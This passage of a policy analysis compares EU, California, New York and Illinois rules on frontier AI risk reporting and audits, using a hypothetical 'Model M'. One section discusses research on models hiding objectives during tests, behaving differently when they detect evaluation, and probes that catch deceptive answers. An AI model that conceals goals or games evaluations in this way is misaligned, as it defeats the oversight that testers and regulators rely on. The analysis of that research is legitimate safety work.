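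Zhu also compared revisions made before and after the Act took effect. Companies did not clearly identify 60% of the changes in three earlier revisions and 67% in five later ones. Zhu acknowledges that eight revisions are too few to show much about whether the Act works. Also, one of the five later revisions was to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company treats as voluntary, and another came from Naver, a South Korean company that may not be subject to the Act.

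### Which disclosures came from the law?

Most of the attackers and safeguard labels in the table probably come from developers' earlier voluntary practice. In May 2025, four months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the measures against misuse and theft that the company was applying to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model described the biological threats the company had considered and reported trials of how much the model helped people acquire weapons. OpenAI's wording about novices was public by July 2025, when committee staff in California quoted it.

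OpenAI's early warning about Astra was also voluntary. Before the release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber abilities. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish such results until it deploys the model.

The laws have more clearly affected which risks the frameworks cover. Anthropic added its first risk tiers for harmful manipulation in March 2026, and OpenAI's framework covers it too. The EU Code requires signatories to assess manipulation, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it. OpenAI also borrowed the Code's phrase about lowering "barriers to entry for malicious actors" and California's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion.

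Developers can also loosen voluntary promises to match legal minimums. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026, it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its changelog that it was adjusting the timing "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU Code both require a review at least once a year.

The Act's main benefit may turn out to be the one Anthropic predicted, that companies won't cut back on disclosure as competition grows. But that is hard to observe, because nobody knows what a company would have stopped publishing without the law. The laws may have had more effect on documents outsiders can't read, such as the Model Reports sent to the AI Office and the internal-use summaries sent to Cal OES.

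## How uniform are the duties, and could audits, standards or federal law change them?

California and New York require almost the same public report. The EU Code requires a much fuller report, which the public doesn't see. The table uses the same grades as before.

| | EU Code (safety chapter) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
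| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; others the signatory identifies | Expert-level help with the same weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting alone; evading control | As in California |
| Assumed attacker | Indirect for misuse, express for theft | Weak indirect duty at most | Weak indirect duty at most |
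| Access conditions | Express for use and integration in general, indirect for an attacker's tools and computing budget | Express for intended uses and general restrictions, none for an attacker's access | As in California |
| Safeguard status | Express for the overall risk, indirect for individual tests | Weak indirect duty at most | Weak indirect duty at most |
| Main reader | The AI Office | The public | The public |
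| Redaction | Only where national security law requires it | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance, with reasons | As in California |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The EU's lower threshold matters for companies just behind the frontier. Mistral AI has signed the Code, but outside estimates put its models below 10^26 operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). If one of those models passes 10^25 operations, Mistral must give the AI Office a Model Report but owes the two states nothing.

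The states differ much less from each other. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law-firm alert, describes their requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. That is nearly right, but New York also requires the frameworks to be detailed.

Few other places have binding rules of this kind. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one and leaving out the United States and China. Sixteen had provisions on at least three of the study's four subjects (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Of the twenty, only the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

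### One model released in three cities

Suppose a developer has signed the Code, earns more than $500 million a year, and used more than 10^26 operations to train Model M. On 1 March 2027, it releases the model in Paris, San Francisco and New York. To assess biological risk, it gave the model a set of virology questions and ran a trial with 40 biology students. It also paid an outside company to attack the model's filters for two weeks.

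All three sets of rules normally require a document by the day of release. The developer could write a single report and publish it in full, but it could also write two. The AI Office's version might include this:

> The risk of biological misuse is low with refusals, filters and account monitoring in place, and moderate when the model is fully elicited. For the second estimate, testers used a version without refusals, gave it laboratory-design tools and allowed it 100 attempts per question. The 40 people in our trial had studied biology but had no laboratory experience.

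The public version might be much shorter:

> We assessed Model M for biological risk under our framework, and it did not reach our threshold. An outside company took part in testing for two weeks.

The developer has dropped both estimates, the students, the tools and the version tested. It may also leave out:

- its assumptions about how people will use the model;
- its Security Goal, which names the thieves it is guarding against;
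- the conditions under which its case for release would fail;
- its whole assessment of harmful manipulation, which isn't a catastrophic risk under either state's definition.

What the public version must add is minor, such as the release date, the supported languages and a way to contact the company.

Writing two versions of the report carries a legal risk. If the developer's threshold concerns the model's own abilities, "it did not reach our threshold" may be untrue of the model without refusals. California's Attorney General could subpoena the developer's copy of the Model Report, which would show that it knew about the higher estimate. The EU's confidentiality rules bind the people who apply the AI Act, so they probably wouldn't protect a company from a subpoena for its own files. Signing the Code removes most of the incentive under SB 53 to avoid testing without filters, because a signatory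 has to estimate the risk without them anyway.

Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that companies will keep two versions of their paperwork, because the model itself can stay the same everywhere and extra paperwork costs little once the model is built. They also cite the opposite view, that the Code could become a worldwide baseline for its signatories because its safety measures apply to the model itself and adapting a model for each market is expensive.

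Both arguments seem right about different things. The developer will probably test Model M once, to the Code's standard, and the filters it then installs will protect people in New York too. But it has no similar reason to publish the results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how open they are, notes that the Code encourages signatories to consider making documentation public but can't require it. Signatories scored 11.2 points higher than other companies on average, mostly because they disclosed more about how their models were used after release. But the index describes the Code's effect so far as minimal, since the Code appeared midway through the index's compilation. The companies that signed may already have been more open.

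### What would an Illinois auditor check?

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, while *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives the date as 7 July. The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

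Lawyers differ on how uniform the duties are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises that Illinois, California and New York now share a "core regulatory template", while Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". On the three assumptions, "template" fits better. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the same four summaries as California and New York, and it uses California's looser wording for frameworks. Illinois adds a requirement that the summaries be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could then compare many reports at once, but the Act doesn't specify any fields, so the reports may contain nothing about attackers to compare.

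The main addition is that, from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section, Section 10, contains the duty to follow the framework, the duty to publish transparency reports, and the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks the whole section therefore has to consider whether the developer's risk claims are misleading, which is hard to do without asking what those claims cover.

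A developer might claim that Model M "does not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon". The auditor could ask for the test records and find that only biology students took part, with the filters on. The auditor could reasonably report this as a material deviation from section 10. But if the auditor checked only whether the developer followed its framework, and the framework promised only "a trial with human participants", the same test would comply.

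Other parts of the Act support the narrower audit. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, the developer's internal controls, and the audit's methods. The Act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the tests were good enough or whether the developer considered the right attackers. An auditor might satisfy the Act by confirming that a lawyer reviewed every risk claim before publication. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would excuse some claims that turned out to be wrong.

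On the other hand, the audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards. That phrase comes from financial auditing, where auditors examine a company's procedures and also give an opinion on its accounts. By analogy, an auditor should examine the developer's risk claims as well as its procedures. The text supports this broader audit, but the first few auditors will probably settle the question in practice. The developer chooses and pays them. It can't make payment depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to keep the audit narrow.

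Developers must give auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. Auditors should therefore be able to find out what Model M's developer assumed. They may not be able to run new tests, because the Act doesn't mention access to the model. The developer may also restrict note-taking and require auditors to work at its offices.

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The summary might contain little more than a finding of substantial compliance. Officials are also entitled only to the redacted version, although the Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The Act sets no separate penalty for failing an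 audit, but the Attorney General could use the findings to sue over the underlying breaches.

### California's auditors without an audit

California passed two laws on outside assessment in September 2026, and neither obliges a developer to be assessed.

SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing an AI model's risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. No developer has to hire one, according to the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If Model M's developer hired one, the organisation could examine whether the model helps trained teams as well as novices, which is a much better check on a risk claim than an audit of procedures. But the client could keep the result to itself, and the organisation's required annual report to the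 state covers its own methods, funding and governance, not the models it assessed.

A developer might still want an assessment as protection in court. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's use of a recognised standard is relevant to the case but not conclusive. That gives the standards some influence over what developers' audits cover.

An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum compliance standards and "advanced safety standards" for assessing models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law instead has the agency convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. The agency must report their findings to the legislature. The groups could recommend that every risk assessment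 state what attacker it assumes, but the law would not require developers to follow the recommendation. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, described the framework as voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the state first. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), this means an audit of "internal controls, processes, or systems" that are necessary for compliance with state law. In this narrow kind of audit, an auditor would check whether Model M's developer had a testing process and followed it, but might never check whether the finding was true.

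AB 1405 requires an auditor's report to give the audit's scope and limitations, including anything within that scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. SB 53 has no such rule for developers. If an auditor had seen only the version of Model M with its filters on, the auditor would probably have to report that as a gap, while the developer could leave the same fact out of its transparency report. But the auditor's report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

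| Law | Who must use it | What the outsider examines | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year from 2028 | Compliance with section 10, including the ban on misleading risk claims | The public and officials, with redactions |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The risks of a model and how to measure them | The client, which need not publish it |
| California AB 1405 | No developer, but auditors must register from 2029 | Internal controls needed for compliance with state law | The audited company |

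The Illinois and California laws might overlap. A San Francisco auditor conducting an Illinois audit would be checking compliance with "state law", but in AB 1405 that term probably means California law, because auditors use the registration form to list which *California* laws they cover.

### Claims that testing can't settle

Audits and better reports would help less if the tests behind them couldn't support the claims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) review 21 laws, codes and policies on AI. They argue that many call for evidence of things that testers can't establish by watching what a model does, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during a test produces the same record as a model that doesn't have one.

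Researchers use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to check a rule's claims and the access outside testers actually have. They judged that outsiders can't currently close this gap for SB 53, but thought controlled access to models could close part of it for Article 55 of the AI Act.

As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal signals. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the researchers had the model's weights and internal signals, which outside testers don't get under current laws. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that such methods aren't mature enough to close the gap by themselves.

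Part of the reply comes from the same paper, in which Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model *has* an ability and can support narrow claims about limits. For example, an ordinary trial can support the claim that "forty biology students using Model M with its filters on did no better than forty with a search engine". The claim that "Model M can't help anyone make a biological weapon" is much harder to support, because the model might have performed below its real ability or the testers might have missed the right prompts. A developer that states its assumptions narrows the broad claim, which makes it easier to support.

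Another reply is that SB 53 requires a summary of the developer's own assessment, not proof that the model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that a company can comply with a law even if nobody can verify its claims, and they deliberately study only whether outsiders could verify them. The audit gap is therefore a reason not to trust the reports too much, but it doesn't justify dropping the requirement to produce them.

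Their definition of "fragile" assurance also supports stating the three assumptions. They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions. Nobody can recreate the conditions of Model M's tests without knowing what they were.

The objection remains strong for loss of control, because a model may behave differently when it can detect a test. Model M's developer could state all its assumptions clearly and still have weak evidence that the model would behave well outside the test.

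### Could the laws bring in a reporting standard?

McCaslin and colleagues have already proposed a standard that covers some of the missing information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting evaluations in system cards and similar documents. Its first version covers only benchmark tests (sets of scored questions or tasks) of chemical and biological abilities.

To meet STREAM's minimum level, a report must explain which ability each test measures and which threat it concerns, including "the type of actor". For full credit, a developer must also justify its choice of test and mention any major limits on the test's relevance to the threat. A developer can describe each threat once and refer back to it, so a long system card wouldn't have to repeat that Model M's virology questions concern people without laboratory training.

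*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses the STREAM standard as a checklist for three reports that developers published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. An official or a journalist could do the same with a new system card, without access to the model. The comparison would show only how well the developer had described its tests, not how good the tests were.

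None of the laws mentions STREAM, but each contains language that might bring it in.

The EU Code uses "state of the art" mainly for methods, such as risk modelling and elicitation, so the phrase probably doesn't cover how developers report them. Measure 7.3 is more promising because it requires "any information relevant to understanding" the results. STREAM says nearly the same thing when it describes the threat behind a test as vital context for interpreting the results. An official who wanted Model M's developer to name the attacker it assumed could cite STREAM as evidence that specialists can't interpret the results without knowing the attacker. A harmonised European standard, which is a technical standard that the Commission has requested and accepted, would be stronger still, because a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

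California's SB 53 mentions "industry best practices" in a provision that encourages better disclosure but doesn't require it. The framework could still make a standard binding, because each large developer must describe in it how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If Model M's developer wrote that it would report biological tests in line with STREAM, it would have to do so or face a penalty. But it could instead write that it had reviewed the available standards and adopted none. A standard from a group of researchers also doesn't become an industry consensus until companies use it. New York and Illinois have the same clause, and New York's office could go further by writing STREAM's minimum into a rule.

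### Federal law and the White House accord

Congress could override any of the state requirements. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal standard for AI reporting and disclosure that would override conflicting state laws. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the RAISE Act is in tension with the administration's preference for one federal law over a "fragmented patchwork". By late November, none of these moves had led to a federal statute.

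The executive order can't repeal a state law, so Model M's developer must keep publishing its transparency report unless a court rules otherwise. A lawsuit might overturn part of a law, most likely on free-speech grounds that developers could already raise. A standard from the Federal Communications Commission could replace the states' reporting duties, but there are serious doubts about whether Congress gave the commission power over AI models.

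A federal statute could change the duties much more, depending on its contents. If Congress blocked state laws without replacing them, the developer could again choose what to publish in the United States, though it would still have to give the AI Office a full Model Report. If Congress copied SB 53, every American report would have to include the same four summaries, and the gaps would be the same nationwide.

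Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the second option. It argues that under SB 53, a company could publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it doesn't think they are important. The group adds that California's legislature can fix its law fairly quickly, whereas amending a federal law can take years. It wants a federal agency to have the power to set standards and change what developers must report. The agency could use that power to require developers to state the three assumptions. This would matter more if Congress also overrode New York's authority to make rules and Illinois's audit requirement.

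Illinois's emergency management agency must designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of the state Act, if the rules have equivalent incident reporting, aim to address catastrophic risk in a similar way and require independent audits. Similar clauses in New York and California cover only incident reporting. The Illinois conditions don't include public risk summaries, so a developer following a designated federal law might argue that it no longer owed Illinois a transparency report, even if the federal law didn't require one. The state could reply that developers count as compliant only "to the extent" that they meet the federal requirements, but it's unclear what that phrase means for a duty with no federal equivalent.

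On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit listed the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Meta had earlier declined to sign the EU Code. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it doesn't displace any state law.

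On those terms, the accord would add little to Model M's public report. An external auditor of internal controls would do much the same job as one under AB 1405, and nobody would have to state assumptions publicly. The accord also wouldn't qualify as a substitute in Illinois, because Illinois requires a substitute to include incident-reporting rules and a compulsory audit.

The accord could still have an indirect legal effect. If Model M's developer announced that it was following the accord and had an outside auditor, it would be making a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If that statement was materially misleading, the Attorneys General of California and, from January 2027, New York and Illinois could sue over it, although nobody could sue the developer just for breaking the accord.

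### Should there be a compulsory template?

The simplest way to close the gap would be a short form that every developer completes for each main risk claim. For Model M, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model M does not significantly help people make a biological weapon |
| Attackers considered | People with a biology degree, no laboratory experience, six months and $10,000 |
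| Access | The public chat product, with no added tools |
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters and account monitoring all on |
| Evidence | A trial with 40 students |
| Not considered | Trained teams; stolen weights |

The best argument for a template is that readers would notice a blank box, whereas they may not notice now that Model M's developer never mentioned trained teams. Illinois's auditors could also check each entry against the test records instead of arguing about what a vague sentence implied. A template would make reports easier to compare too, which GovAI says the AI Office has trouble doing now.

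Stating the assumptions would take developers very little work, because they already know them. The security objection is also weak, as it is for the EU's reports.

Some arguments against a standard form are stronger. Developers could fill it in with vague phrases, such as "a range of malicious actors", and a regulator would have to decide how much detail is enough. Developers might also consider only the attackers listed on the form. If it listed novices, trained teams and states, developers might test against those and ignore a lone expert using several models at once. An official definition of "novice" could also be wrong and hard to change.

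According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is too early to assess in detail how the new transparency rules will affect companies' risk management or actual harm. A cautious legislator could reasonably wait for evidence before adding to the rules, but that evidence will be hard to gather if developers don't report what they tested.

Most of these objections apply to a detailed template that sets the attackers, the tests and the acceptable answers. They are much weaker against a form with open fields, which lets the developer choose which attackers to consider and requires only that it name them. Developers could still fill the fields with empty phrases, and the "not considered" box is probably the best defence against that. A developer that claims to have considered "a range of malicious actors" and leaves that box blank implies that it considered everyone, which is risky if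 it tested only students.

The form would work least well for loss of control, where the model itself may be the attacker. For that risk, Model M's developer would need different fields, covering what the model could access, who was monitoring it, and whether it could detect that it was being tested.

New York's office could probably adopt the form by rule, and the AI Office could put the same questions in its guidance on Model Reports. California and Illinois would probably need new legislation to require the form, although both must produce annual reports that can recommend changes to their laws.
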